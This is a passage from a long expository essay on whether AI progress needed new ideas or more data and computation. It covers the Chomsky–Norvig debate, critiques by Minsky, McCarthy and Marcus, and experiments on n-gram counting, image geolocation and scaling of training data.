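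Norvig agreed that no Markov chain can handle all of English, but pointed out that other probabilistic models can handle these sentences. A *probabilistic context-free grammar*, for example, builds a sentence as a tree, using rules that each have a probability. One rule can pair "she" with "fiddles" and another "I" with "fiddle", however many words come between them. A tree's probability is the product of its rules' probabilities, so if no rule pairs "she" with "fiddle", that combination has a probability of zero. Such a model uses sentence structure, as Chomsky thought necessary, and can still learn its probabilities from data.

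Norvig also had a good answer to Chomsky's most famous example. In 1957 Chomsky wrote that "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and "furiously sleep ideas green colorless" is not, although no English speaker had come across either. He later argued that any new sentence must have a probability of zero, which would make probability useless for grammar. But smoothing gives new sentences a small probability. Fernando Pereira, who co-wrote "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data", trained a model on newspaper text that gave the grammatical sentence a probability 200,000 times higher than the other. Norvig worried that newspapers might have quoted Chomsky, so he trained a cruder model on books from 1800 to 1954. It still made the grammatical sentence about 10,000 times more probable.

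The proof in the fifth point is a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold about a game. One player picks a language from an infinite set and reads out sentences from it, and the other has to work out exactly which language it is. If the languages have tree-like grammars, no strategy is certain to succeed. But children don't need to learn their language exactly. In 1969 J. J. Horning proved that a learner can approximate a tree-like grammar as closely as desired if the grammar includes probabilities. Norvig agreed that people have some innate ability to learn language, but thought it might be a general one that also works for other things.

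Chomsky had also argued that no child could learn a billion parameters in the 100 million seconds of childhood, since that would mean learning ten every second. Norvig replied that nobody thinks children learn the parameters one at a time.

### What an explanation adds

Norvig won most of the argument about what probabilistic models can do, but one of his examples supports Chomsky. When the justices of the US Supreme Court meet, each shakes hands with all the others, so *n* justices make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. The court has at most nine justices, so a table listing the number of handshakes for zero to nine justices gives the same answers as the formula. Norvig said that the table and the formula therefore describe the same theory, but he added that the formula is more useful if Congress adds a justice. The table has no entry for ten justices, whereas the formula gives 45 handshakes.

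So an explanation can satisfy curiosity and also let people deal with cases outside their data, which connects the complaint about explanation to the one about capability. A program that has only learned something like the table may fail when somebody adds a tenth justice.

Chomsky's picture of science was also too narrow. The linguist Mark Liberman, who had studied under Chomsky, replied in Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* that Chomsky had combined two arguments, for explanation over prediction and for artificial experiments over observing nature. The history of bee research goes against the second. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on bees, began after a laboratory scientist had "established" that they are colour-blind, which he doubted from watching them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how one bee spent its time over 25 days. Liberman thought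 these researchers' main problem was too little data, and that they would have been glad to follow millions of bees.

A reader of Liberman's post added the example of Johannes Kepler, who worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's observations. Isaac Newton later explained those laws with gravity. The example supports both sides, since Newton's theory had to agree with Kepler's laws, but Kepler's laws did not explain why the planets move as they do.

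Better programs could not settle this dispute, because Chomsky had already accepted that statistics might predict better than science does. The dispute continued into the 2020s. Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that "modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language". In *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, Hao (2025) replied that the troubles of Chomsky's school reflected its limited social ambitions and had little to do with scientific rigour.

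### Minsky and Winston on what went wrong

Two AI researchers on the MIT panel were unhappy with their own field. Marvin Minsky, one of its founders, asked why nobody could send a robot to repair the damaged nuclear reactors in Japan. He said robotics had made a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". Students now built robots that played soccer or danced, he said, but did not make them smarter. He wanted to go back to the old days. Pinker had asked both him and Chomsky the question about statistics, but the session ended before Minsky could answer.

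Patrick Winston, who had run MIT's AI laboratory for many years, offered to simulate Minsky's account of the past 20 years of progress. He then paused and announced that the simulation was over. Winston thought the trouble had begun in the 1980s, for three reasons:

- AI had turned out to be useful, and commercial work distracted researchers.
- The Cold War ended, and sponsors wanted quick demonstrations instead of basic science.
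- The field split into groups around methods, such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference, each with its own conferences.

He considered the third the most harmful, because people who organize a conference around a method tend to choose problems that the method can already solve. He called this "mechanistic Balkanization". The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to Winston's alternative, which was to study how people understand stories.

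Winston's idea at least shows what a new concept might look like. If you hear that Sebastian kissed Erin, you know that he touched her, although nobody said so. Winston thought that people work this out by imagining the scene, using the same parts of the mind they use to see. Nobody then knew how to build this into a program. Liberman was sceptical, writing in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* that a similar approach by Roger Schank had faded in the 1980s. Schank wrote in to disagree.

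Liberman reported that most people in related fields believed the opposite of Minsky's version of history. In their view, the AI of the 1960s and 1970s had led "into an impassable swamp" and progress had resumed when researchers turned to statistics. Minsky had not wanted to reduce intelligence to logic either. Mike Travers, a former student of his, told Liberman that Minsky considered statistics a useful tool for finding structure in experience, but that the structure was what mattered to him.

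### McCarthy: the computers were fast enough

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, told Moravec in the 1970s that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs more than faster machines. McCarthy (2007) still held this view in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, where he wrote that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec estimated that the computer he had used under McCarthy was about 100 million times too slow to match a brain.

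McCarthy argued that if people do a task better than a computer, or if the computer needs an enormous number of calculations to keep up, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. His main example was chess, where Deep Blue examined many millions of positions for every one a human player examined. He thought people had turned chess from a scientific problem into a competition, as if geneticists raced fruit flies instead of studying them.

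Go programs were still very bad in 2007, which McCarthy called a "scandalous weakness". He thought this was because human players divide the board into parts, study each part, and then consider how the parts affect each other. Chess programs looked at the position as a whole and made up for it with speed, but speed was not enough in Go.

McCarthy showed that programmers lacked an efficient method, but an inefficient one may still succeed if computing becomes cheap enough. Deep Blue won at chess without the understanding that McCarthy wanted. Sutton later made a similar argument, and programs that combined search with learning eventually beat the best players at Go too.

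McCarthy had better evidence outside games. MYCIN, a program from 1974, diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood better than medical students or practising doctors, but its designers had given it no way to represent a patient, a hospital or death. McCarthy thought common sense was where AI was furthest from people, despite decades of research. He believed a program that learned like a child would work one day. At the time, though, programs did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. What they could learn also depended on the kinds of fact they could represent, so faster computers would not help a program that had no way to represent a patient.

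McCarthy also wrote that "most AI researchers" thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that therefore nobody could predict when human-level AI would arrive. This was his impression, not a count. It is compatible with Liberman's remark that most people in the field believed in statistics, because a researcher could credit statistics with real progress and still expect it to fall short of human intelligence.

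### Goertzel's visit to Google

Google had more data than almost anyone, so it was a natural place to look for people who disagreed with McCarthy. Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AI company called Novamente, gave a talk there in May 2007 and described the visit in the blog post *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?*

Norvig introduced the talk with a joke, which Goertzel recorded from memory. Larry Page had asked Norvig whether Google should be doing something about human-level AI. Norvig went back to his desk, extended the planning software's calendar to 2030, and entered "Human-level intelligence" for that year. Within an hour, somebody had added a Macintosh version for 90 days later. Goertzel took this as a sign that Google was not seriously trying. Norvig told Goertzel he was building useful tools that would also help future researchers.

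Goertzel thought that Google's approach would not produce general AI even if the company tried to build it, because he saw general AI as "a deep conceptual problem" that had more to do with understanding how thinking works than with good code and masses of data. An anonymous friend of his, who had interviewed for a job at Google, said that the company had enough money and engineers but too few thinkers.

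Goertzel agreed that general AI would also need lots of data and engineering. Novamente planned to start its programs in virtual worlds such as Second Life and give them Wikipedia and other texts later. So he disagreed with Google mainly about what had to come first. His business was built on the opposite view from Google's, and the post does not identify the missing concepts, so the post is better evidence of what people like Goertzel believed than of who was right.

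One of Goertzel's readers gave a more useful example. Google's translation program, translating a sentence about a boat going through a lock into Spanish, had used *cerradura*, the lock on a door. The reader thought that a program with any sense of context would have used the word for a canal lock. The mistake fits the complaint about capability, but it also fits the view that the program needed more data, since a large enough collection of text would include many sentences about boats in canal locks.

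Goertzel predicted that if Google ever had a general AI, it would have bought it rather than built it. Google later bought DeepMind, whose founders also thought important ideas were missing.

### What nobody had shown by 2010

The best reason to think AI needed new ideas was that no known method had improved in the way the optimists required. Faster computers and bigger datasets help only if some program can turn them into more general intelligence. Branwen had in 2004 dismissed forecasts like Moravec's for this reason.

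No result available in 2010 showed a narrow program becoming a general one simply by growing. Scene completion had improved with more photographs, but it still only filled holes in them, and programs that read handwritten digits were far from holding a conversation or using common sense.

But researchers had only just begun to train large networks, and the failure of small ones to show general intelligence was little evidence about networks thousands of times larger. The human brain, a very large network of fairly simple cells, was also a reason for hope. It proved that some such network could be intelligent, though not that backpropagation would find it. So in 2010 it was reasonable to doubt that known methods would be enough, but much harder to justify Goertzel's confidence that they would not be.

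### Marcus on causes, abstraction and composition

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had studied under Pinker, described in more detail what neural networks lacked. In November 2012, the month after Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in Florence, Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* about *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers. He called it important, but said it had no way to represent causal links, such as the one between a disease and its symptoms. He also expected it to have trouble with abstract ideas like "sibling" and "identical to", and saw no obvious way for it to make logical inferences. Marcus quotes the passage in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018).

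Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, expanded this into ten concerns. Three of his examples show what he meant:

- Tall children know more words than short ones. A network can easily learn this correlation, but has more trouble representing the reason, which is that children grow while they are learning to talk. Stretching a child would not improve the child's vocabulary.
- If a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21, you can tell at once whether you have one. A network of the time could not learn from a definition and might need thousands of examples.
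- If a sentence reports that a teenager "who previously crossed the Atlantic" has set a flying record, one clause sits inside another. Most networks treated a sentence as a plain row of words, and Marcus thought this left them with poor substitutes for structure, such as a word's position.

The second and third examples are about abstraction and *composition*, building new meanings from familiar parts. The third is also a version of Chomsky's point about eagles, but Marcus used it to predict what programs would get wrong rather than to ask what they could explain.

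Marcus had experiments to support him. Robin Jia and Percy Liang had tested 16 programs that answered questions by finding the answer in a passage. When they added a misleading sentence to each passage, average accuracy fell from 75% to 36%. For example, they added a sentence about Jeff Dean, a fictional quarterback in the "Champ Bowl", to a passage that named John Elway as a Super Bowl quarterback. In another study, a program that had learned the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved its paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that it had never learned what a paddle or a wall was.

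### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus thought most of these failures had the same cause, and he had found a simple example of it in 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number. He entered each number in binary, with one input unit per digit, so 14 was 1110 and 15 was 1111. He used only even numbers for training, then tested the networks on both even and odd ones.

The networks copied the even numbers in their training data and some new even numbers, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for instance, one network output 14. Extra units and layers did not help.

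Backpropagation explains the result, because it corrects each link's weight in proportion to the value coming in on that link. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input unit was always 0 during training, and the weights on its links were never corrected. The network learned that the last output should be 0, because that was right every time. When it got 1111, it copied the first three digits and put 0 at the end, producing 1110, which is 14.

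The examples did not prove the network wrong, because "copy the number" and "copy the number but end it with 0" give the same answers for every even number. People choose the first rule because it seems more natural, but nothing in the network's design favored it. A designer could build in this preference by making the network use the same weights for every digit, much as a convolutional network uses the same weights across a picture. Marcus agreed that convolution solves some problems of this type but thought there was no general solution.

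The other remedy is to add odd numbers to the training data. That is easy here, and it resembles the advice of Halevy and colleagues to collect, for many tasks, so many examples that hardly anything new falls outside them. Marcus thought this could not work for language, because people keep producing sentences and meanings that nobody has met before. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the world a very large collection leaves out, and whether a network trained on it learns the general rule. Marcus could not settle either question with his small networks.

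### What would have proved Marcus wrong?

Marcus called deep learning a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and wrenches. He wanted to keep it and combine it with *symbol manipulation*, the use of rules that contain variables. The rule *f*(*x*) = *x* works for 15 as well as 14, because *x* can stand for any number. Ordinary software consists of such rules. They had not been enough to produce common sense either, as McCarthy's complaints show, and Marcus accepted that symbols would not succeed on their own.

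Some leaders of deep learning also thought that something was missing. Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers, said in 2018 that he wanted to extend it to "reasoning, learning causality, and exploring the world". Thomas Dietterich, an early machine-learning researcher, objected that nobody had proved any limits on what deep learning could do. Marcus granted this, but thought that its failures were strong evidence of limits.

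It is harder to say what would count against Marcus. Most of his ten concerns describe deep learning "thus far", so a later success would not make them false as descriptions of 2018. His broader claim was that deep learning needed other techniques to reach general intelligence. But in a 2001 book he had distinguished networks that carry out operations on variables from networks that do not, and argued that only the first sort could account for human language. If a large network learned to use variables during training, Marcus would have been right that intelligence needs them, but wrong if he thought that people had to build them in. The second point matters more to someone deciding whether to fund a new design or a larger network.

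### Which kind of AI should safety researchers prepare for?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, expected new insights into intelligence to come before human-level AI. He objected to neural networks mainly because nobody could see how they worked, which would make it extremely hard to build one safe enough to trust with great power. He did not deny that they could work, but he preferred designs that people could analyse mathematically from the start. He later admitted that he had misjudged how soon neural networks would succeed.

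If he had been right that AI needed new insights, much of the research on making existing networks safe might have been wasted, because the dangerous systems would have worked differently from those networks. Studying goals and decisions in general would have made more sense, because the results would have applied to any design.

In 2016 Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the case for preparing for AI built from known methods. This can be sensible even for someone who doesn't believe that known methods will probably be enough. Researchers can experiment on existing neural networks, but they can only guess at the faults of a design that nobody has invented. There may also be less time to prepare if known methods are enough, because no great discovery would be needed first that could alert people that human-level AI was close.

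## Do simple methods win as data grow?

Whether known methods could ever be enough depends partly on how their performance changes as they get more data. Halevy and colleagues wrote in 2009 that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They did not say which kind would do better if both had the same data, but other researchers had begun to test this in 2001.

### Five learners and a billion words

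Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft pointed out in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* that most language researchers in 2001 still compared their learning programs on a million words of text or less. *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* describes their experiment with a thousand times as much text.

The task was to choose between words that people often confuse, such as "weather" and "whether" or "their" and "there". Banko and Brill picked it because nobody has to label the data by hand. Any well-edited text already contains the right word, so a program can hide the word, guess it and check the answer. They used ten such pairs and a billion words of training text from news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature. They tested on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* and used no text from that newspaper in training.

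They compared five learners. The simplest only counted neighbouring words. To fill the gap in "the ___ was", it checked whether "weather" or "whether" had appeared more often between "the" and "was" in its training text. If neither had appeared there, it used the counts for the word before the gap, then those for the word after it, and finally chose whichever word was more common overall. The other four, which included a perceptron and decision trees, combined clues in more elaborate ways.

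All the learners kept improving as the text grew, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase. The worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best learner with one million. The counting program needed only 10 million words to beat all the others at one million. Banko and Brill suggested that the field might gain more from collecting text than from inventing further learning methods for small collections. When they trained one learner on portions of the million-word Brown Corpus, its accuracy seemed to be levelling off, so a smaller experiment would have hidden the continued improvement.

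The ranking of the five programs changed as the data grew, which people who cite the experiment often leave out. When all five had the same data, the counting program, which was the simplest, was among the best at one million words and the worst at a billion, while the learner that had been worst at one million improved a great deal. The counting program probably fell behind because a program that looks only at the two neighbouring words soon learns most of what it can from them, whereas one that can use more of the sentence has more left to learn.

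The experiment therefore supports Halevy and colleagues' claim that simple methods can win when they have more data, but not the idea that they win when the amount of data is equal. It covers one easy task, and Banko and Brill could not run one of the five learners on more than 100 million words. They also did not tune any of them, so the learners' exact ranking at a billion words may not mean much.

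### Errors that more text does not fix

Banko and Brill then examined by hand a sample of the mistakes that the winnow learner still made after training on a billion words. They attributed 57% of the sampled mistakes to missing data. In "It's baseball's only team-owned spring training site", for example, the useful words near the gap had never appeared in training. More text could fix such mistakes, and Banko and Brill thought that grouping similar words might also help. Such grouping is close to the latent analysis that Halevy and colleagues later advised against.

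Another 42% of the remaining errors came from contexts that were ambiguous to the program. In "It's like you're king of the hill", the word "your" would fit just as well between "like" and "king", and only the whole sentence shows that "you're" is correct. More text cannot help a learner with these cases if it keeps using the same features. The last 1% were mistakes in the newspaper. These percentages come from only one learner, which made far fewer errors by this point than it had at one million words.

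A year later, James Curran and Miles Osborne of the University of Edinburgh found that more data did not always solve an even simpler problem, estimating how common a word is. In *A very very large corpus doesn’t always yield reliable estimates*, they took 1.145 billion words of newspaper and newswire text and recalculated each word's frequency after every 5 million words. Most of the very common words they plotted, such as "the" and "of", were within about 10% of their final frequency after the first 5 million words. "Speculation" took about 800 million. The estimate for "tightness" never settled, although the word occurred 2,652 times.

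Words come in bursts. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use in the collection, and "tightness" was very rare until it suddenly became popular. This makes a count of 2,652 less accurate than it would be if each occurrence were independent, like a coin toss. The typical error would then be the square root of the count, or about 2%. Curran and Osborne deliberately kept the articles in their original order. Shuffling them would have made the estimates settle much sooner, but on an average that describes neither the periods when a word was common nor those when it was rare.

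Curran and Osborne concluded that large collections require more work on statistical models, because a good model has to account for what a text is about. They agreed that more text helps with words that would otherwise be missing from a program's data. Their result is still a problem for the hope that counting alone would be enough, since a word's frequency is the easiest thing about it to count.

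### Stupid backoff

The best evidence for simple methods comes from translation. Programs of the time combined two models. One scored how likely an English sentence was as a translation of the foreign one, and the other, an n-gram model, scored how likely it was as English. The n-gram model might, for instance, give "the green witch" a higher score than "the witch green". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) reports that Google's translation group trained n-gram models on up to 2 trillion tokens.

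For sequences missing from the text, Brants and colleagues used a very simple smoothing method they called "stupid backoff". The program uses the longest sequence it can find and multiplies the score by a fixed penalty for each word it drops. In a patent application with the same title, Brants and colleagues (2008) suggest a penalty of 0.4.

A course lecture, Boyd-Graber's *Language Models* (2011), has a collection small enough to work through by hand: "I am Sam", "Sam I am" and "I do not like green eggs and ham". It has 14 words. Suppose the program remembers two words and has to score what might follow "Sam I":

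- **"am"**: "Sam I" occurs once, and "am" follows it. The score is 1/1 = 1.
- **"do"**: "Sam I do" never occurs, so the program drops "Sam". "I" occurs three times and "do" follows it once. The score is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.13.
- **"ham"**: neither "Sam I ham" nor "I ham" occurs, so the program drops both words and uses the overall frequency of "ham". The score is 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/14, or about 0.01.

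Probabilities have to add up to 1, but the scores of the ten different words in this collection add up to about 1.26. This doesn't matter for translation, because the program only has to compare sentences.

Kneser-Ney, the best smoothing method of the time, is more complex. It subtracts a little from the count of every sequence in the text to leave room for new ones, so that the results are real probabilities. It also takes into account how many different words each word follows. "Angeles" is common but comes almost only after "Los", so Kneser-Ney gives it a low probability after anything else, whereas stupid backoff would use its overall frequency and overrate it. These adjustments require more computing. By Boyd-Graber's count, training takes five rounds of processing on a cluster of machines, compared with three for stupid backoff.

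As Brants and colleagues added text, translations made with stupid backoff came closer in quality to those made with Kneser-Ney. This makes sense because a program with more text finds more of the full word sequences and falls back on shorter ones less often. Boyd-Graber told students that stupid backoff eventually overtook Kneser-Ney, and concluded that with enough data, a method that needs less computation can outperform one that is otherwise better.

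An advantage of this kind lasts only as long as the better method requires too much computation. In *N-gram Counts and Language Models from the Common Crawl*, Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen describe a Kneser-Ney model trained on 975 billion tokens of English web text. Better software had greatly reduced the computation needed to train such models, and a model of 535 billion tokens took one machine just over eight days. They could not have used the counts that Google released in 2006, because Franz and Brants had removed the rare sequences, which Kneser-Ney needs.

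Buck and colleagues also measured what more text does for translation. They added different amounts of Spanish web text to an English–Spanish program and scored it with BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches human translations on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Web text added | 2012 test | 2013 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 | 30.9 |
| 50 million lines | 36.3 | 31.5 |
| 200 million lines | 36.6 | 31.8 |
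| 1.3 billion lines | 37.7 | 32.0 |

Increasing the data 26-fold, from 50 million lines to 1.3 billion, raised scores by 1.4 points on one test and 0.5 on the other. These gains may be overstated, since some of the test sentences might already have been on the web. The English web model predicted news articles better than models trained on smaller, cleaner collections, but in French a model trained on the cleaner collections combined did slightly better than the web model.

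### Simple rules with learned features

In vision, simple methods did best when they used learned features. In 2011, Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng tested a program with a single layer of learned features. It cut small patches from pictures, grouped similar patches into clusters and described each picture by how close its patches were to the cluster centres. With 4,000 clusters and an ordinary classifier, it correctly classified 79.6% of the pictures on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of object and 50,000 training pictures. This beat every published result, including those of deeper networks. But a year later, Krizhevsky and colleagues reported about 89% from a four-layer convolutional network in their AlexNet paper. The single-layer program's lead had depended on how well people could train deep networks in 2011.

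Guessing where a photograph was taken is a better test of data against method, because three groups used the same 237 test photographs. The first group, James Hays and Alexei Efros, introduced im2gps in 2008. It used six kinds of hand-engineered features to compare each photograph with about 6.5 million others with known locations, and returned the location of the closest match.

At Google, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) divided the world into 26,263 cells, small in cities and large in the countryside, and trained a deep convolutional network, *PlaNet*, to predict which cell a photograph was taken in. Training took two and a half months on 200 processor cores. PlaNet easily beat im2gps, but Weyand and colleagues acknowledged that it had learned from 91 million photographs, 14 times as many as im2gps. Efros had objected to this sort of comparison.

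Hays then returned to the problem in *Revisiting IM2GPS in the Deep Learning Era* (Vo, Jacobs and Hays, 2017), which kept the photographs and the nearest-neighbour rule of 2008 but replaced the hand-engineered features with learned ones. These came from a network that the three had trained first on ImageNet and then on locating the im2gps photographs.

| Program | Features | Photographs (millions) | Within 200 km |
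|---|---|---|---|
| im2gps, nearest neighbour (2008) | Hand-engineered | 6.5 | about 15% |
| im2gps, improved version | Hand-engineered | over 6 | 32.1% |
| PlaNet (2016) | Learned | 91 | 37.6% |
| Vo and colleagues' own network, naming the cell | Learned | over 6 | 34.6% |
| Nearest neighbour (2017) | Learned | over 6 | 40.9% |
| 100 nearest neighbours (2017) | Learned | over 6 | 44.3% |
| 100 nearest neighbours (2017) | Learned | 28 | 47.7% |

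The test set has only 237 photographs, so each one is worth 0.4 percentage points, and the three-point gap between PlaNet and the plain nearest-neighbour rule could be luck. The rule's rise from 15% to 40.9% is too large to be luck. The photographs and the rule were essentially the same in both cases, so the better features account for the rise.

The simple rule also did better than a network with the same photographs. Vo and colleagues' network placed 34.6% of the test photographs within 200 km when it named the cell directly, and 40.9% when it only provided features for the nearest-neighbour rule. They think the visual world is too complex for a network to memorize, whereas the nearest-neighbour rule can use every stored photograph. Halevy and colleagues had recommended memorizing for a similar reason. On larger test sets, though, the network was better at identifying the country or continent,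 for which a general impression is more useful than an exact match.

Adding photographs helped less than changing the features. With the plain nearest-neighbour rule, increasing the collection from over 6 million photographs to 28 million made almost no difference (40.9% and 40.5%). The larger collection helped only when the program looked at 100 neighbours and chose the place where they were most concentrated. The extra 22 million photographs came from a different collection, and Vo and colleagues found that the original ones supplied over half of the closest matches, although they were less than a quarter of the total. Photographs similar to those in the test helped more than a larger number of dissimilar ones.

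### The same text with a different method

For language, the most direct comparison is to train a counting model and a neural network on the same text. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) lists results for a standard collection of a billion words. The results are given in *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely words, so lower is better.

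| Model | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word model with an older smoothing method | 1.74 | 79.9 |
| Five-word model with Kneser-Ney smoothing | 1.76 | 67.6 |
| Model that also counts sequences with gaps in them | 33 | 52.9 |
| Recurrent neural network | 20 | 51.3 |
| All of them combined | not given | 41.0 |

A recurrent network reads text one word at a time and carries a summary of what it has read, so it has no fixed window. It clearly beat the ordinary n-gram models, but it had more than ten times as many parameters, and an enlarged counting model did almost as well. At a billion words, it was still reasonable to believe that counting could compete. Combining the models worked much better than using any single one, so they must have been good at predicting different words.

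It is harder to believe that counting word sequences in more text would have been enough to match GPT-3. Google's 2007 n-gram model, a table of such counts, used up to 2 trillion tokens, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion. The table held up to 300 billion word sequences, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. Yet GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, and nobody reported a similar ability in the n-gram model, which helped translation programs choose fluent English.

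OpenAI had filtered its text more carefully than Google, whose collection was not as good. When Buck and colleagues removed duplicate lines from their own English web text, about 80% of it disappeared. The line "Add to", probably from shopping buttons, had appeared more than 1.3 billion times. But even if four fifths of Google's text had been worthless repetition, the remaining 400 billion tokens would still have been more than GPT-3 used.

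No amount of text could have given the n-gram model these abilities, because its window is too short. If a prompt gives three examples of a task and then a new question, the examples are already outside a five-word window when the answer begins, so the model would give the same answer without them.

So the difference between the two models cannot come from the amount of data or the number of parameters. It could come from the network's design or from the computing used to train it, and this comparison can't separate the two. GPT-3's training took around a trillion calculations for every token of text. Counting a token takes only a handful, and more would not improve the counts. This favours Larry Page's bet on computation over the bet on stored examples.

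### Counting without a window

If the short window were the only problem, a counting model that could look back any distance might do much better. Liu, Min and colleagues built one in *Infini-gram* (2024). It finds the longest run of words at the end of the text so far that also occurs somewhere in the collection, and predicts whatever came next there. That run might be 15 words long in one case and only three in another.

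A table could not hold counts for sequences of every length. Even for sequences of five tokens, a table for 1.4 trillion tokens of text would fill 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues instead used a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. This sorting puts all the places where "strong tea" occurs next to each other. The program finds the first and last of them by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, then subtracts one position in the list from the other to get the count. Each search takes about 40 steps in a list of 1.4 trillion positions, and a count took less than 20 milliseconds on average. The text and list together took 10 terabytes and worked for sequences of any length. In all, Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as Google had used in 2007.

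The researchers tested the method's predictions by giving it 360 billion tokens, a little more than GPT-3's training text, and removing documents that overlapped too much with the test. It gave the correct next token a probability of more than one half 47% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary five-token model built from the same text. When the method could match at least 15 previous tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

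Such long matches were the exception. In at least half of the positions tested, the sequence formed by the last seven tokens had never occurred in the 360 billion. A token is often shorter than a word, so this is close to Matt Mahoney's guess in 2007 that ten terabytes of text would give exact matches of about five words. Removing the limit on memory had helped, but the program still usually worked from a handful of words, because the collection contained no longer match. Gary Marcus was right that people keep producing new sentences, ones not found even in a collection of this size.

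The program was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases such as "born in", and names that had already begun. After "educated at Tr", for example, it produced "inity College". It was poor at supplying facts, such as the first piece of the right name. Liu and colleagues think it had too little context for this. To predict where a particular person studied, a program may have to connect the sentence with a name several lines earlier, and the exact words in between are unlikely to occur anywhere else.

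Counting still improves the predictions of a large neural network. Liu and colleagues combined the predictions of their counting program, which drew on up to 1.8 trillion tokens, with those of Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. This lowered the perplexity of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, from 4.65 to 3.95. The 13-billion-parameter model with counts reached 4.42, better than the largest model without them. In cases where an earlier check had found that the largest model did very badly, the counting program was still right more than 20% of the time.

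Yet the same mixture could make a model worse at writing. In early trials, the counting program sometimes suggested a completely irrelevant word, and the text after it went off topic. Perplexity doesn't measure this problem because the test always supplies the real text before each word, so one bad prediction can't affect the next, whereas a model generating its own text has to continue from its mistakes.

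Liu and colleagues also used their program to check how much neural networks copy. When they had models always choose the most probable next token, larger models produced text that matched the collection in slightly longer stretches, and the counting program predicted that text more often. They took this as a sign that larger models memorize more. Branwen had suggested that networks turn to general rules when memorizing becomes too difficult, but these networks seem to have kept memorizing as they grew. They may also have learned general rules, since a larger network has room for both.

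## Does scale bring new abilities or only better scores?

Halevy and colleagues gave scene completion as their example of a threshold of sufficient data. James Hays and Alexei Efros had made it work by going from thousands of photographs to millions. If other abilities appear in the same way, tests on small systems may be no help in predicting what a larger one will do. But if the threshold came from how people judged the results, the improvement may have been gradual.

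### A program that fills holes in photographs

Earlier programs removed a garbage truck from a photograph, for example, by extending the surrounding texture into the gap. They could continue a lawn, but they could not invent the missing roof of a house. Hays and Efros (2008), in *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs*, looked for the missing piece in about 2.3 million other photographs from the web:

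1. The program lays a 4-by-4 grid over each photograph and records the colour of each cell and the strength of its edges in six directions and at five scales. This makes 480 numbers for edges and 48 for colour.
2. It compares the damaged photograph with all the others, ignoring the hole, and keeps the 200 closest.
3. It slides each of these over the hole at three sizes to find where it best matches the 80 pixels around the edge.
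4. It cuts out a piece along the line where the join will show least, then blends the colours.
5. It shows the 20 best results to the user, who picks one.

Hays and Efros first tried their scene matching with 10,000 photographs and found the results "very discouraging". Using a million photographs brought "a qualitative leap in performance", but they reported no results for collections of sizes in between. Hays's lecture slides, *Big Data*, likewise compare matches from 20,000 photographs with matches from 2 million.

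The improvement from a hundredfold increase in photographs could still be gradual. If photographs varied in ten independent ways, the increase would bring the closest match only about 1.6 times closer, and the program has no threshold distance at which its behaviour changes. However, a slightly closer match can be far more useful. Hays and Efros found that two photographs reliably showed the same kind of scene only when their edge numbers were very close. With a poorer match, the program might put ducks on a city pavement because the pavement looks like a lake.

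The change looks sharper because the user chooses from 20 results. If each result independently has a 1% chance of being convincing, the user has an 18% chance of finding at least one that is. If the chance for each result rises to 5%, the user's chance rises to 64%.

Hays and Efros also asked 20 people to tell real photographs from altered ones. With unlimited time, people judged 37% of the program's pictures to be real, compared with 10% of an older method's pictures and 87% of real photographs. After ten seconds, they had marked only 34% of the program's pictures as fake. The program's success therefore depended partly on how long people looked. The test used only the large collection, so it did not measure how success grew with the number of photographs. The program could do something earlier ones could not, but there is no good evidence that this ability appeared suddenly.

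### Three hundred million labelled pictures

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) tested picture collections of several sizes. Google had an internal set of 300 million pictures that an algorithm had labelled using web pages and user feedback. About 20% of the labels were wrong; some pictures of tortoise-shell glasses, for instance, were labelled "tortoise".

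Sun and colleagues trained a 101-layer network on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million pictures and on the full set of 300 million, then adapted each version to find objects in photographs. The scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. They saw no sudden jump, and the scores were still rising at 300 million.

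The gains were small for so much data. On a standard detection test scored out of 100, a network trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures scored 34.3, and one trained on 250 times as many pictures scored 36.7. Training on both sets raised the score to 37.4.

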